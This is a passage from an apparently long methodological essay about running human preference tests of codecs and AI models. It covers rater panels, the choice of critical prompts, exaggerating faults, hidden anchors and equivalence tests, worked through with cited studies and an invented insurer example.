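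*Crowdsourcing MUSHRA Tests in the Age of Generative Speech Technologies* (Lechler, Moradi and Balic, 2025) compared in-house experts with people recruited on Prolific and on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), another website for small paid tasks. Candidates had to recognize spoken digits in noise and complete a practice question. The researchers later disqualified anyone who, on more than 20% of the questions, scored the anchor above the original or gave everything except the anchor the same score. They also removed outlying scores automatically, although the ITU advises investigating such scores and removing them only after finding an error.

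Experts, Prolific raters and MTurk raters all ranked the four codecs in the same order. The experts supplied four to six ratings per recording, while average scores took about 15 ratings to stabilize on Prolific and about 25 on MTurk. MTurk scores also bunched near the top of the scale. When the researchers repeated the tests months later, the MTurk results correlated at 0.99 with the first round but only about 0.90 with the experts' scores, which shows that a crowd can be very consistent and still biased.

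These studies suggest that training makes listeners' ratings more precise without changing their preferences much. But the studies mostly compared products that ordinary listeners could also rank, so they provide less evidence about products that only experts can tell apart.

Experienced and untrained listeners can also weigh the same faults differently. Rumsey, Zielinski and colleagues (2005), in *Relationships between experienced listener ratings of multichannel audio quality*, studied surround sound that they had degraded by removing frequencies or merging channels. Experienced listeners' ratings of overall quality predicted untrained listeners' preferences adequately. The experienced listeners' separate ratings of tone and spatial accuracy predicted those preferences better, because the two groups gave these qualities different weights.

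### Expert and lay readers of AI writing

Experts and ordinary readers can disagree about which text is better when they judge AI writing. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked AI models and writers from Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes for passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors. In one condition, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro worked from instructions and examples. In the other, the researchers first fine-tuned ChatGPT (trained it further) on one author's complete works.

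Twenty-eight MFA-trained readers and 516 other college-educated readers compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which. The paper reports odds ratios, which convert to these shares of the vote for the AI passage.

| Question and AI version | MFA-trained readers | Other readers |
|---|---|---|
| Better writing, prompted AI | 27% | 57% |
| Better writing, fine-tuned AI | 58% | 70% |
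| Closer to the author's style, prompted AI | 29% | 51% |
| Closer to the author's style, fine-tuned AI | 74% | 80% |

Trained and ordinary readers had opposite preferences on writing quality when the AI was prompted. More votes from ordinary readers would only have made their preference for the AI passages more certain. The trained readers also agreed with one another much more often. Their kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.41, compared with 0.08 for ordinary readers. Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute the low figure to diverse tastes, though guessing could also have contributed.

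The trained readers may have been reacting partly to signs of AI authorship. Before fine-tuning, the more confidently an automatic detector classified a passage as AI writing, the less they liked it. After fine-tuning, the detector flagged only 3% of the AI passages, and the trained readers preferred the AI writing. Fine-tuning may have improved the prose or just removed the signs that gave it away. The paper favours the first explanation, that it removed real flaws such as clichés. The trained readers were also judging work by people with the same training, although nobody judged their own passages.

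*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports a similar change using majority votes. The gap between experts and lay readers on writing quality fell from 38.7 percentage points to 6.7 after fine-tuning, and the remaining gap was not statistically significant. The paper suggests that the AI writing had become indistinguishable even to trained writers. However, each group judged only 90 comparisons in that condition, so the gap has a margin of error of roughly 14 points and is compatible with the statistically significant 12-point gap that Chakrabarty and colleagues found.

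### Raters who recognize AI text

Recognizing AI text is a different skill from judging its quality, but the task has a known right answer, so it shows how widely raters can differ. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid freelancers $2 per article to say whether a person or an AI had written it. Of the first five freelancers, four performed at about chance level, and the fifth, who edited AI text every day, was almost perfect. The researchers then recruited four more people with a background similar to the fifth's, all of whom did well.

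On the first 60 articles, the five frequent users detected 92.7% of the AI articles on average and wrongly flagged 3.3% of the human ones. The other four people detected 56.7% and wrongly flagged about half of the human articles. Over all 300 articles, a majority vote of the five frequent users was wrong only once. Nobody had trained these five or told them which answers were right.

Asking people a simple question about their work was therefore a faster way to find good raters than testing a random crowd would have been, although nine people are a small sample. Asking how confident they were would have helped much less, because the non-experts rated their confidence at 4.03 out of 5 and the experts at 4.39.

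Experts could also become less accurate when the model changed. One of the five experts detected between 87% and 100% of the articles by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 17% of those by the newer o1-pro, and none when o1-pro had instructions to sound more human. This expert had relied too much on informal language as a sign of human writing. Developers who keep the same panel for several generations of models therefore need to screen it again for each one. ITU similarly checks listeners' expertise within each test.

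Skill at recognizing AI text can also bias preference tests, because a rater who recognizes a model's style may vote for or against that model even when its name is hidden.

### When experts disagree

Agreement can be low even among professionals. In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) had two groups of five graphic designers compare posters, logos and other designs by four image models. Each designer saw the four designs for a prompt in pairs and chose the better one on a single criterion, such as typography or colour. The designers had four to ten years of experience and earned about $90 an hour. Based on the reported hours, each comparison took about 24 seconds and cost about 60 cents.

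| Votes of the five designers | Observed | If all five guessed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 17.3% | 6.3% |
| 4 to 1 | 36.1% | 31.3% |
| 3 to 2 | 46.6% | 62.5% |

The designers agreed more often than they would have by guessing, but nearly half of the pairs split three to two. The paper reports that a single designer sided with the majority 74% of the time and treats this as a ceiling for AI models that imitate the panel. That figure overstates agreement because each designer's own vote counts toward the majority. Five people voting by coin toss would side with their majority 69% of the time. The table implies that two designers chose the same image in 58% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Designers with identical taste who each independently picked the better image 70% of the time would agree equally often.

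The designers agreed most on whether the text in the image matched the request (61%) and least on colour harmony (55%). This fits the idea that experts agree more when there is something definite to check. The designers also had different thresholds for faults. When Zhu and colleagues asked them to flag elements that the prompt hadn't called for, one designer found major problems in 3% of the images and another in 26%. Group training with shared examples, as in BS.1116, might have reduced that difference.

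Zhu and colleagues also looked for groups of raters with opposite tastes. They counted how often the majority preferred image A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random votes would produce such a cycle for 21% of prompts, and the researchers expected opposing groups to produce more. They found cycles for only 6% to 15% of prompts, depending on the criterion, and concluded that there were no such groups.

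This conclusion is too strong. If three designers ranked the images A, B, C, D and the other two ranked them in reverse, the majority vote would always match the three, and no cycle would appear. The positive average agreement makes such a split unlikely, but one designer could still disagree with the rest. In each group, one designer repeatedly appeared in the pair that disagreed most. Instead of excluding these designers, Zhu and colleagues suggest collecting a second round of judgements or giving more weight to votes on which the panel agrees. A second round is better because it would show whether the dissenters' tastes were consistent.

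### Whose preferences count

The main objection to a trained panel is that it doesn't represent the people who will use the product. Lechler and colleagues argue that a large, diverse crowd may reflect customers' opinions better and avoid giving too much weight to experts. The writing results support them. A publisher who wanted to please general readers would have chosen wrongly by following the MFA-trained panel, at least for the prompted AI.

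ITU accepts part of this objection, saying that BS.1116 results are not primarily meant to apply to the general public and that in principle they hold only for the listeners who took part. The demanding procedure is meant to reveal problems that customers may discover only after long use. The same reasoning applies to a hidden bug in a program, since users who don't notice it when they vote may care a great deal when the program fails a month later.

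Experimenters can avoid some of the conflict by having one group find faults and another judge how much they matter. Suppose ordinary voters split evenly between two models that summarize contracts. A panel of lawyers first checks how often each model leaves out a deadline or changes an obligation. Then a representative sample of customers sees pairs of summaries with these faults marked, and chooses between a smooth summary with a fault and a clumsier one without it. The surround-sound study divided the work similarly. Experienced listeners rated tone and spatial accuracy, and ordinary listeners' preferences determined how much each one mattered.

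Marking a fault can make people care more about it than they would in everyday use, so the customers' choices may overstate its importance. The experimenter can measure this effect by showing another sample of customers the same pairs without the marks. If customers show a clear preference when the fault is marked but split evenly when it isn't, they care about the fault but don't notice it unaided.

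The division works less well for fiction or visual design, where experts may disagree about what counts as a fault. Someone who points out a cliché is already judging what makes writing good. The developer then has to decide whose taste the product should serve, and recruit raters from that group.

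## Choosing prompts and laying out the comparison

Even a well-trained panel will split its votes between two models if the prompts never expose a difference. For example, both models may explain well why bread dough has to rest, but one may give poor advice to a baker who writes that her kitchen is at 30 °C, her dough is unusually wet and she has to leave for work in two hours.

### Critical material

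Both listening standards permit only critical material, meaning excerpts that strain the systems under test. The ITU notes that no excerpt suits every test, so experimenters have to look for new ones for each system in each experiment. The search usually takes a long time, but a test without critical excerpts will be inconclusive because it will fail to reveal differences between systems.

A group of skilled listeners who know what faults to expect selects the excerpts from a very broad range of recordings. For MUSHRA, the ITU requires the group to include every system under test in the selection process and to document that process. A test needs roughly one and a half times as many excerpts as systems, and never fewer than five. The excerpts should not be so enjoyable or irritating that listeners stop concentrating on the faults.

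The group may use anything that a station might broadcast, and should consider how often each kind of material is on air. But ITU bars synthetic signals designed to break a specific system. It gives no reason, but a likely one is that codecs discard different parts of the sound, so an engineer who knows how a codec works could probably build a signal that makes it sound bad. The result would then depend on which codec the engineer chose to attack, and would have little to do with what audiences hear.

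For AI models, the equivalent is a natural but demanding prompt, such as a customer's long, rambling email with several separate complaints. A string of odd characters that makes one model repeat itself would not qualify, because no customer would send it.

An experimenter might start with 500 real prompts and have every model answer all of them. A few subject experts then read the answers without being told which model wrote which, and keep 50 prompts on which the answers differ in ways that matter. The models should write new answers for the actual vote, since a prompt may have made the list only because one model gave an unusually bad answer the first time.

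The group needs to see every model's answers because choosing prompts by one model's failures makes the test unfair to that model. Suppose two models are equally good, and each fails on a different 20 of 100 prompts. If the group keeps only the 20 prompts on which model A fails, model B wins all of them. If it keeps all 40 on which either model fails, each model wins 20.

### Reporting a selected set

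Choosing demanding prompts makes a difference between models quicker to find but harder to interpret. Suppose such prompts make up 10% of real use, and model A wins 70% of the votes on them and 50% on everything else. Its overall share is then 0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 50% = 52%. By the 2.63/δ² rule, showing A's lead takes about 66 votes on the demanding prompts and 6,575 on a random sample of real use.

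Announcing that people prefer A 70% of the time would be badly misleading. The experimenter should state where the prompts came from, who chose them and by what rule, how many the group rejected, and what share of real use the chosen prompts represent, so that readers can work out the 52% for themselves.

The 52% still assumes that votes on ordinary prompts split evenly. If B wins 52% of those votes, A's overall share falls to 50.2% and its lead nearly disappears. Ruling this out would take thousands of votes on ordinary prompts. Critical prompts can therefore show with relatively few votes that two models differ, and on what, but not which one people would prefer overall.

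### Automatic selection

Reading hundreds of sets of answers is slow, so researchers have tried to automate the choice of prompts. Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt in *Which Prompts Make The Difference?* They measured how far two models diverged in the probabilities each assigned to the words of its own answer, and ranked the prompts from largest divergence to smallest.

When the researchers compared two sizes of the model Flan-T5, the top fifth of the list produced 55% fewer ties than a random selection, and with two sizes of another model, Dolly, it produced 22% fewer. When they compared Flan-T5 with Dolly, the same measure left the number of ties almost unchanged. They explain that models from different families produce fewer ties to begin with. They acknowledge that the method can over-represent some kinds of challenge, and suggest using it to decide which prompts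 to judge first, not which to discard. Fewer ties help only if the extra decisive votes tend to favour the same model instead of splitting by taste.

In *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?*, Zouhar, Cui and Sachan (2025) tested several rules for choosing texts, using past human evaluations of machine translation. Choosing the most difficult texts, as measured by an automatic metric of translation quality, was only slightly better than choosing at random. A text that every system translates badly is as uninformative as one that every system translates well. The best rule was to choose the texts whose translations differed most between systems.

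Selection matched the rankings from random sampling with about 70% of the human annotations. Under the 2.63/δ² rule, a preference margin about 20% larger would give the same saving. This is worthwhile but far smaller than the hundredfold saving in the example above, which assumed that the few prompts responsible for the whole difference were already known. Lee's attempt to concentrate votes on the most revealing types of prompt also gained little.

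Sometimes experimenters have to choose the items before any system has produced an answer. *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* (2025) addressed this problem for WMT, an annual translation competition whose 2024 texts had become so easy that the best system for each language nearly always scored at least 90 out of 100. A model trained to predict translation quality from the source text alone identified difficult texts better than GPT-4o did, though it strongly favoured long ones. The paper also warns that choosing texts by how badly certain systems translate them biases the test against those systems. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organizers sampled texts by difficulty for the 2025 competition.

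Another method, which began in image quality research, is to choose the items on which competing models disagree most. *Sample-Efficient Human Evaluation of Large Language Models via Maximum Discrepancy Competition* (2024) used it to choose prompts for a human comparison of eight language models. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) applied the idea to reward models. The method suits reward models well because when two of them favour different answers to a prompt, a human vote can show which one is wrong.

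Harder prompts may not always be necessary. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), researchers took problems that the leading models of a period had all solved, and kept only correct solutions. An AI judge then compared pairs of full transcripts, including the models' reasoning and tool use. Predictions of performance on harder problems based on these comparisons had about a fifth of the error of predictions based on the saturated scores alone. Scoring one transcript at a time did not reliably beat predictions from the saturated scores.

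The method failed when models changed sharply. Judges calibrated on models from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025. The method also measures something different from a preference vote. Someone who reads a model's working can learn how capable the model is, but a user who sees only the final answer may have no reason to prefer one correct answer to another.

### Short excerpts and direct comparison

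ITU's rules for laying out a test make small differences easier to hear. Each has a rough counterpart for text and code.

| Rule for sound | Reason | Counterpart for text and code | What may be lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excerpts of about 10 seconds | Listeners tire less and can compare more of the excerpt | Short passages on the same point | Structure, and contradictions between distant parts |
| Near-instant switching | Only short-term memory for sound is reliable | Matching passages side by side, or both programs run on the same input | The order in which each answer makes its points |
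| One quality per trial | Several questions at once can confuse listeners | One criterion per reading | How raters weigh one criterion against another |
| At most 12 items on a screen | Overloaded listeners judge less accurately | Two to four answers | Direct comparison of all the models |

The 10-second rule comes from MUSHRA and is mainly meant to keep a grade from depending on one part of the excerpt. In a longer excerpt, the beginning, the end or a single moment that the listener keeps replaying can decide the score. The ITU accepts longer excerpts when a fault needs time to appear, as with a sound that moves slowly around the listener, but the experimenter must justify the choice.

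For text, that exception would apply often. A contract summary may give one deadline on the first page and another on the ninth, and a rater who sees only one page at a time can't notice the conflict. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* reports that removing any one third of the transcripts made no significant difference to predictions in mathematics or coding, but that removing the last third clearly made them worse in cybersecurity. The judges were AI models estimating general ability, whereas a human vote on a particular answer may depend on a single sentence. WMT has moved in the opposite direction from the codec testers, towards whole documents of several paragraphs.

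A reasonable compromise is to have raters compare matching passages first and then vote on the complete answers. If the two results differ, the experimenter can look for a fault that appears only in the complete answers.

Near-instant switching matters less for short texts, because a reader can look back at the page. It becomes important with two 20-page reports, because a reader may have forgotten how the first handled a point by the time they reach it in the second. Placing matching passages side by side solves this, but someone has to decide which passages match. The layout also makes omissions unusually obvious, since a missing paragraph leaves a blank space beside the other report's paragraph.

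When listeners rate several qualities, ITU recommends that they rate overall quality first. The same order seems sensible for text, because a rater who has just been looking for factual errors may give them more weight than usual in an overall rating.

The limit of 12 items would be far too high for text. Reading twelve 300-word answers takes 15 minutes at 240 words a minute, whereas listening once to twelve 10-second excerpts takes two minutes.

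### Sharper criteria

Vague criteria can also hide a difference. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which an AI judge scored how well models played a character. The first scoring guide asked only for scores from 1 to 5 on coherence, accuracy and faithfulness to the character. The judge gave full marks for coherence when a mildly introverted character delivered a confident speech several paragraphs long.

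A second guide had ten narrower criteria, but two Kimi models scored 4 or 5 on most of them. The third guide added five criteria based largely on counting, each scored from 1 to 10. For example, the judge counted the concrete proposals in an answer and took off two points for every character trait that the answer contradicted.

The average gap between the two models grew from 1.3 points to 3.0. Huang and colleagues recognize that the longer scale inflates this increase, so they divide the gaps by 5 and 10 and report a rise from 26% to 30% of the scale. But a scale from 1 to 5 spans four points, and one from 1 to 10 spans nine. As a share of those spans, the gap went from 32.5% to 33.3%, practically no change.

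The new criteria left more room for improvement, since the stronger model averaged between 6.2 and 8.7 on them. But with counting, an answer with six mediocre proposals can outscore one with two excellent ones.

The paper's distinction between two kinds of ceiling is more useful than its numbers. Scores may bunch at the top because the criterion isn't specific enough, which a better criterion can fix, or because the models behave alike, in which case no criterion will separate them. Huang and colleagues give an example of the second kind from emotional support, where the judge scored whether a model recognizes a crisis and directs the user to professional help. That criterion was already specific, but the leading models all still scored near the top.

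They propose rewriting the criteria as a test. If the gap between the models widens considerably, the old criteria were too blunt. If it barely changes, they infer that the models are alike, but this inference is weak because the prompts may have been too easy or the judge not good enough. In another of their experiments, countable criteria reduced disagreement among strong AI judges by 85% but hardly helped a weak one.

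*RuACT* (2026) provides better evidence that narrower criteria can reveal differences. The researchers had one model write eight answers to each medical question in a set, and looked for criteria that no longer separated the answers. Splitting these into narrower criteria raised the average contrast between answers from 0.053 to 0.365. They chose the narrower criteria using one set of answers and measured the contrast on another, so chance differences in the first set can't explain the gain.

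AI models did all the scoring, and a larger contrast doesn't show that the differences would matter to a patient. To limit this problem, *RuACT* keeps the total weight of the original criterion unchanged when splitting it.

### Enlarging the faults

Image engineers go further and exaggerate the faults. The JPEG committee, which sets image compression standards, developed a method called AIC-3 for pictures that are very hard to tell from the original. It combines three techniques that *Subjective Image Quality Assessment with Boosted Triplet Comparisons* (2021) tested separately and together.

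1. Zooming shows part of the picture at twice its normal size.
2. Amplification doubles the difference between each pixel and the original. If a pixel has a value of 100 in the original and 103 after compression, the viewer sees 106.
3. Flicker replaces the picture with the original and back again, changing ten times a second.

Viewers see two compressed versions of a picture side by side, each alternating rapidly with the original so that differences show as flicker. They choose the one that flickers more strongly or answer "not sure". Testolina, Jenadeleh and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-grained subjective visual quality assessment for high-fidelity compressed images*, tried this with five pictures, five codecs and ten levels of compression. They collected about 440,000 responses from MTurk workers, including some from a separate test that did not exaggerate the differences.

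The results are measured in just noticeable differences (JND). Two pictures are one JND apart when viewers pick the more damaged one 75% of the time, the same threshold as for the discrimination limit. Viewers comparing compressed pictures with the original reached 75% at about the fourth level of compression in ordinary viewing, and at about the second when the differences were exaggerated. Exaggeration made the differences about twice as large on the JND scale, which roughly doubled the precision of the results and, for small margins, would cut the votes needed to about a quarter.

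Control trials were still needed with exaggeration. On identical pairs, viewers favoured the right-hand picture. The researchers then discarded every batch of responses that scored below 70% on comparisons between an original and its most damaged version. This removed 551 of the 1,166 exaggerated batches, and the preference for the right disappeared.

The exaggerated scores overstate what people see in ordinary viewing, so the researchers converted them with the formula

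ordinary score = ax + bx²

where x is the exaggerated score. They chose a and b to fit the ordinary comparisons, and the converted scores generally agreed with those comparisons within the margin of error. But the best values of a and b were different for each combination of picture and codec. Suppose two codecs both have an exaggerated score of 2. With a = 0.5 and b = 0, the first has an ordinary score of 1.0. With a = 0.3 and b = 0.05, the second has 0.8. They look equally damaged when exaggerated, but the first looks worse in normal use.

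*JPEG AIC2026* (Jenadeleh, Sneyers and colleagues, 2026) reports that AIC-3 has since become an international standard. *Subjective Visual Quality Assessment for High-Fidelity Learning-Based Image Compression* (2025) extended it to JPEG AI, a codec based on machine learning. Jenadeleh and colleagues note that such codecs may invent plausible details. An invented blade of grass could flicker strongly against the original yet look natural to someone who sees only the compressed picture. Whether that is a fault depends on the use, since a doctor reading a scan would object to invented detail that might not bother someone looking at holiday photos.

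For text and code, the safest way to enlarge a difference between models is to show raters more output at once. Suppose one model makes a serious error in 1% of its answers and another in 2%, and raters spot every error but guess when they see none. If they compared single answers, they would need about 105,000 votes to show which model is better. If they compared batches of 20 answers from each model, 18% of the first model's batches and 33% of the second's would contain an error, and about 470 votes would be enough. Each vote would take 20 times as much reading, but the total reading would be less than a tenth as much. Batching doesn't change the errors, and a regular user may well see 20 answers in a week. However, it is optimistic to assume that raters spot every error, especially in a long batch.

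Highlighting faults, or using AI tools that point raters to them, is more like amplification because it changes what raters notice. Those votes also need converting, using a smaller set of votes collected without the highlighting. If raters split evenly on the real pairs in ordinary reading, those pairs can't be used for the conversion, so the experimenter also needs some larger faults, such as the answers with planted false statements. Testolina and colleagues did much the same by including pictures up to about 2.5 JND from the original.

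The conversion shows how visible a difference is in ordinary use, not how much it matters. A developer can reasonably ignore an awkward phrase that becomes noticeable only with highlighting, but a wrong drug dose can harm a patient even if nobody notices it.

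## Deciding whether two systems are really equal

Even with demanding prompts and skilled raters, two models may split the votes evenly. Developers often want this result. If a new model costs half as much to run and people like its answers just as well, the developer can replace the old one. But careless raters and easy prompts also produce even splits. Before calling two models equal, the developer has to show that the raters could have noticed a difference and that any remaining difference is too small to matter.

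### Showing that raters could have noticed

Under BS.1116, a null result (no difference found) is valid only if the experimenter shows that the test was sensitive enough to detect a difference. When several codecs seem fully transparent, the ITU recommends adding anchors with faults that earlier research has shown experts can detect but inexpert listeners can't. The anchors check the equipment and the room as well as the listeners, because poor headphones would hide a fault in an anchor just as they would in a codec.

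The experimenter either scatters the anchors among the other items or presents them in a separate test, then applies the usual t-test to each listener's results. If every listener identifies the anchors, the experimenter can treat the null result as evidence of transparency, at least for those listeners and items. If any listener fails, the null result is inconclusive, because that listener may lack the skill or something else in the test may be hiding faults. The experimenter then has to replace the listeners who failed, make any other changes that might make the test more sensitive, and run it again.

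The anchor's difficulty matters because an anchor that everyone can tell from the original shows only that people were listening. Grusec and Thibault, in *MUSICAM Listening Tests Report*, used such an easy anchor when they tested the MUSICAM codec in Ottawa in 1990 and 1991. Thirty listeners heard an original recording followed by a second version, which they graded on the five-point scale. The second version was the original again, a coded copy, or an anchor that had passed through the codec 14 times.

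| Second version | Average grade |
|---|---|
| The original again | 4.60 |
| Coded once | 4.58 |
| Coded 14 times | 3.27 |

Grusec and Thibault concluded that the codec appeared transparent. They argued that the experiment's sensitivity was beyond criticism, partly because the listeners had heard the damage in the anchor. But few of these listeners had much experience with coding faults, so even inexpert people could hear that damage. The listeners also marked the original down by an average of 0.4 when they compared it with itself, which suggests that they often imagined faults.

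A more experienced panel had already tested the same version of the codec in Stockholm, on the same ten excerpts, and found a small but reliable difference. The panel also used a different method, with three versions in each trial, so experience may not be the only reason it found the difference.

A harder anchor would have been simple to make. In another of the Ottawa tests, listeners heard no fault after two passes through the codec at this bit rate, but they heard one after five. Three or four passes, which Grusec and Thibault didn't try, might have separated the skilled listeners from the rest.

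The researchers also worried that the anchor's obvious faults might have distracted listeners from tiny ones. They therefore ran a second experiment with 35 listeners, a short training session and no anchor. Again, the listeners heard no difference. This makes distraction an unlikely explanation, but without an anchor, the second experiment had no check on its sensitivity.

### The tone that the panels missed

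Even experts can miss a fault that they aren't listening for. The Stockholm panel worked for Swedish Radio, the national broadcaster, which tested codecs in July 1990 and in April and May 1991 (Grewin and Rydén, 1991). The broadcaster had developed the three-version trial with a hidden reference, the kind of trial that BS.1116 later recommended.

Stereophile's *The AES Workshop on Data Compression* (1992) reports that Swedish Radio's tests involved 60 expert listeners and more than 20,000 trials. Swedish Radio concluded that two codecs were good enough for broadcasters to use. Bart Locanthi, an engineer who chaired an Audio Engineering Society committee on such codecs, then asked Swedish Radio for a tape of coded music. He said he heard several peculiar sounds almost immediately, most obviously a steady tone at 1.5 kHz. Swedish Radio's staff were surprised to have missed the tone, but they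 heard it once he pointed it out.

The core of this story is fairly well supported. Locanthi told it to a convention in October 1991, and a second reporter, Mitchell, also wrote in *"Low bit-rate" coding* that Locanthi had found false tones that all the listening panels had missed. But both reports appeared in the same magazine and depend on Locanthi's word. Robert Harley, who wrote the fuller one, worked from memory and notes because Locanthi's recorded speech was missing from the workshop cassettes. Neither report mentions a blind test or a measurement of the tone, although a steady tone should be easy to measure.

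Later versions of the story are less reliable. The Absolute Sound's *The Blind (Mis-) Leading the Blind* (2008) adds that Locanthi needed less than ten minutes, a detail missing from the 1992 report, and uses the story to argue that blind listening tests are flawed in general. The story doesn't support that conclusion, because the Swedish listeners reportedly heard the tone as soon as they knew about it. The likelier problem is that nobody had told them to listen for one. A blind test that included a similar tone in its training examples might well have caught it.

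The story shows only that 20,000 trials can miss a fault if the listeners are attending to other things. It isn't a clean example of a mistaken null result, because the panel in the first round did hear a small fault in MUSICAM. John Atkinson, Stereophile's editor, reasonably concluded in the magazine's *blind double blind and not so blind* that a null result means only that people could not detect a difference, if there was one, under the conditions of that experiment.

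Anchors have the same limitation, because they test raters only on the kinds of fault that the experimenter thought to plant. An experimenter can reduce the risk of missing other kinds by letting a few specialists explore both models' answers freely before the vote, as Locanthi did with his tape. The experimenter can then add any new kinds of fault they find to the training examples and the anchors.

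### No significant difference is not no difference

Suppose model A wins 54 of 100 votes. The result is not statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval for A's true share runs from 44% to 64%. The models may be equal, B may be slightly ahead, or A may have a large lead. Now suppose A wins 5,120 of 10,000 votes. This result is significant, but the interval runs only from 50.2% to 52.2%, so the lead is too small to matter for most purposes.

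An ordinary significance test therefore can't establish equality, and it rewards anyone who hopes for a null result and collects few votes. An equivalence test puts the burden of proof the other way round. The experimenter has to rule out every difference large enough to matter, which takes these steps:

1. Before collecting any votes, fix M, the largest preference margin that would not matter. With M = 0.05, the models count as equal if A's true share is between 45% and 55%.
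2. Collect the planned number of votes, n.
3. Calculate the 90% confidence interval, which is A's observed share plus or minus 1.645 × 0.5/√n.
4. Call the models equal within the margin only if the whole interval lies between 0.5 − M and 0.5 + M.

The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the experimenter has to reject two possibilities, each with a 5% risk of error. One is that A leads by more than M, and the other is that B does.

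The number of votes follows from these steps. The interval extends 1.645 standard errors on each side of the observed share. If the models are truly equal, the observed share will itself fall within 1.645 standard errors of one half in 90% of tests. To have a 90% chance of success, M must therefore equal the sum of the two, or 3.29 standard errors:

M = 3.29 × 0.5/√n, which gives n ≈ 2.71/M²

Showing equality within five percentage points takes about 1,080 votes. Within two points, it takes about 6,800.

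These numbers apply only if the models are exactly equal. If A's true share is 52%, which is still within the five-point margin, a test with 1,080 votes has only about a 63% chance of confirming that the share is within the margin. Raising that chance to 90% would take about 2,400 votes. A developer who cares only whether the new model is worse can test for that alone, which takes about 860 votes if the models are equal.

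The experimenter should also avoid checking the result repeatedly and stopping once it looks significant. BS.1116 says a test needs no more listeners once the results reach adequate statistical significance. Stopping then saves money but raises the risk of a false alarm. If two models are equal and the experimenter checks at five evenly spaced points, using the usual 5% level each time, the chance of finding a "significant" difference at least once is about 14%. It is safer to fix the number of votes in advance or use a stricter significance level for each check.

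Guessing helps an equivalence test succeed. Given enough votes, a panel that always guesses will make any two models appear equal. The second Ottawa experiment comes close to this problem. The variances that Grusec and Thibault published imply an average difference of about 0.002 grades between the codec and the original, with a margin of error of 0.03. That would satisfy almost any equivalence test, yet the Stockholm panel had heard a difference. A narrow interval shows that the experimenter measured these listeners' grades precisely, but only the anchors can show whether the listeners could hear the faults.

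### A complete test of two models

In this invented example, an insurer uses model A to answer customers' questions. It would like to send some questions to model B at busy times, provided that neither model's answers are noticeably better.

To plan the test, the insurer sets M at five percentage points and the number of votes at 1,200, slightly more than the minimum. An expert chooses 1,200 demanding questions from 3,000 customer questions, and both models answer them. The expert also writes anchor pairs, each with a sound answer containing ten factual statements and a reworded version in which some of the statements are false. In a pilot, ten claims handlers choose the sound answer in 80% of the pairs with one false statement, while ten customers do so in only 54%. BS.1116 asks for this kind of anchor. The insurer will count the test as sensitive only if the final panel chooses the sound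 answer in at least 70% of the pairs with one false statement.

**Screening.** Thirty other claims handlers each judge 20 pairs with one false statement. The 24 who get at least 14 right join the panel.

**Voting.** Each rater compares A and B on 50 questions that no other rater sees. These are mixed with 15 new anchor pairs and five identical pairs, which present the same answer in two wordings. Raters must choose one answer in each pair, and a computer randomizes which answer appears on the left. At three minutes per trial, each rater needs seven half-hour sessions.

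The anchors in the main test have to be new because some raters pass the screening partly by luck, so their screening scores would make the panel look better than it is.

| Comparison | Votes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sound answer against one false statement in ten | 120 | 78% choose the sound answer |
| Sound answer against two in ten | 120 | 89% choose the sound answer |
| Sound answer against four in ten | 120 | 98% choose the sound answer |
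| Identical pairs | 120 | 55% choose the left-hand answer |
| Model A against model B | 1,200 | 51% choose A |

The panel scores 78% on the hardest anchors, so the test counts as sensitive. The slight preference for the left could be chance, and it can't systematically favour either model because the sides are random. The 90% interval for A's share, 48.6% to 53.4%, lies entirely within the margin of 45% to 55%, so the models are equal within that margin.

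The insurer then checks whether the votes were independent, since one rater's habits, such as favouring long answers, may affect all 50 of their votes. It calculates A's share separately for each rater and finds a standard deviation of 8 percentage points across raters. Calculating the interval from these 24 shares instead of the 1,200 votes widens it to 48.2% to 53.8%, which is still inside the margin.

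The same figure shows whether raters' opposite tastes are cancelling out. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 7 points, but it would be about 16 points if half the raters chose A 65% of the time and the other half chose B 65% of the time.

Even so, two systems can fall within the margin and still differ in a way the insurer might care about. One false statement moves the vote 28 points away from an even split. If B's answers matched A's except for one extra false statement in 14% of them, A would win about 54% of the votes, which is roughly the upper end of the wider interval. An insurer that can't accept that many errors should choose a smaller M or, better, have experts check the facts directly.

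The costs below assume $40 an hour for raters and $80 for the experts.

| Item | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the questions | 10 | $800 |
| Writing 100 anchor and identical pairs | 50 | $4,000 |
| Pilot | 20 | $800 |
| Screening 30 candidates | 30 | $1,200 |
| 1,200 votes on A and B | 60 | $2,400 |
| 480 control trials during the vote | 24 | $960 |
| Analysis | 16 | $1,280 |
| **Total** | **210** | **$11,440** |

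About 60% of the money pays for the pilot, the screening and the control trials. Without them, the insurer would have paid $4,480 for the same 51% result, but could not have known whether the raters were guessing. A second test with new raters could reuse the control pairs and skip the pilot, so it would cost about $6,600.

### Reaching a verdict

The anchors are essential when one model's lead is small or absent. They matter less when the lead is clear, because raters who consistently favour one model must have noticed a difference. Guessing by poor raters would make a real lead look smaller, but it wouldn't create one.

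With enough votes, a lead can be statistically significant and still lie within the margin, as in the example with 10,000 votes. The experimenter should then report the lead but treat the models as equal for the decision that M was meant to inform.

The table applies these rules with a margin of five points. The examples are invented and assume independent votes.

| Verdict | Interval for A's share | Hard anchors | Example | What to do next |
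|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model is better | The 95% interval excludes 50%, and the 90% interval extends outside 45–55% | Not essential | A wins 56% of 1,200 votes | Prefer A, and report the size of its lead |
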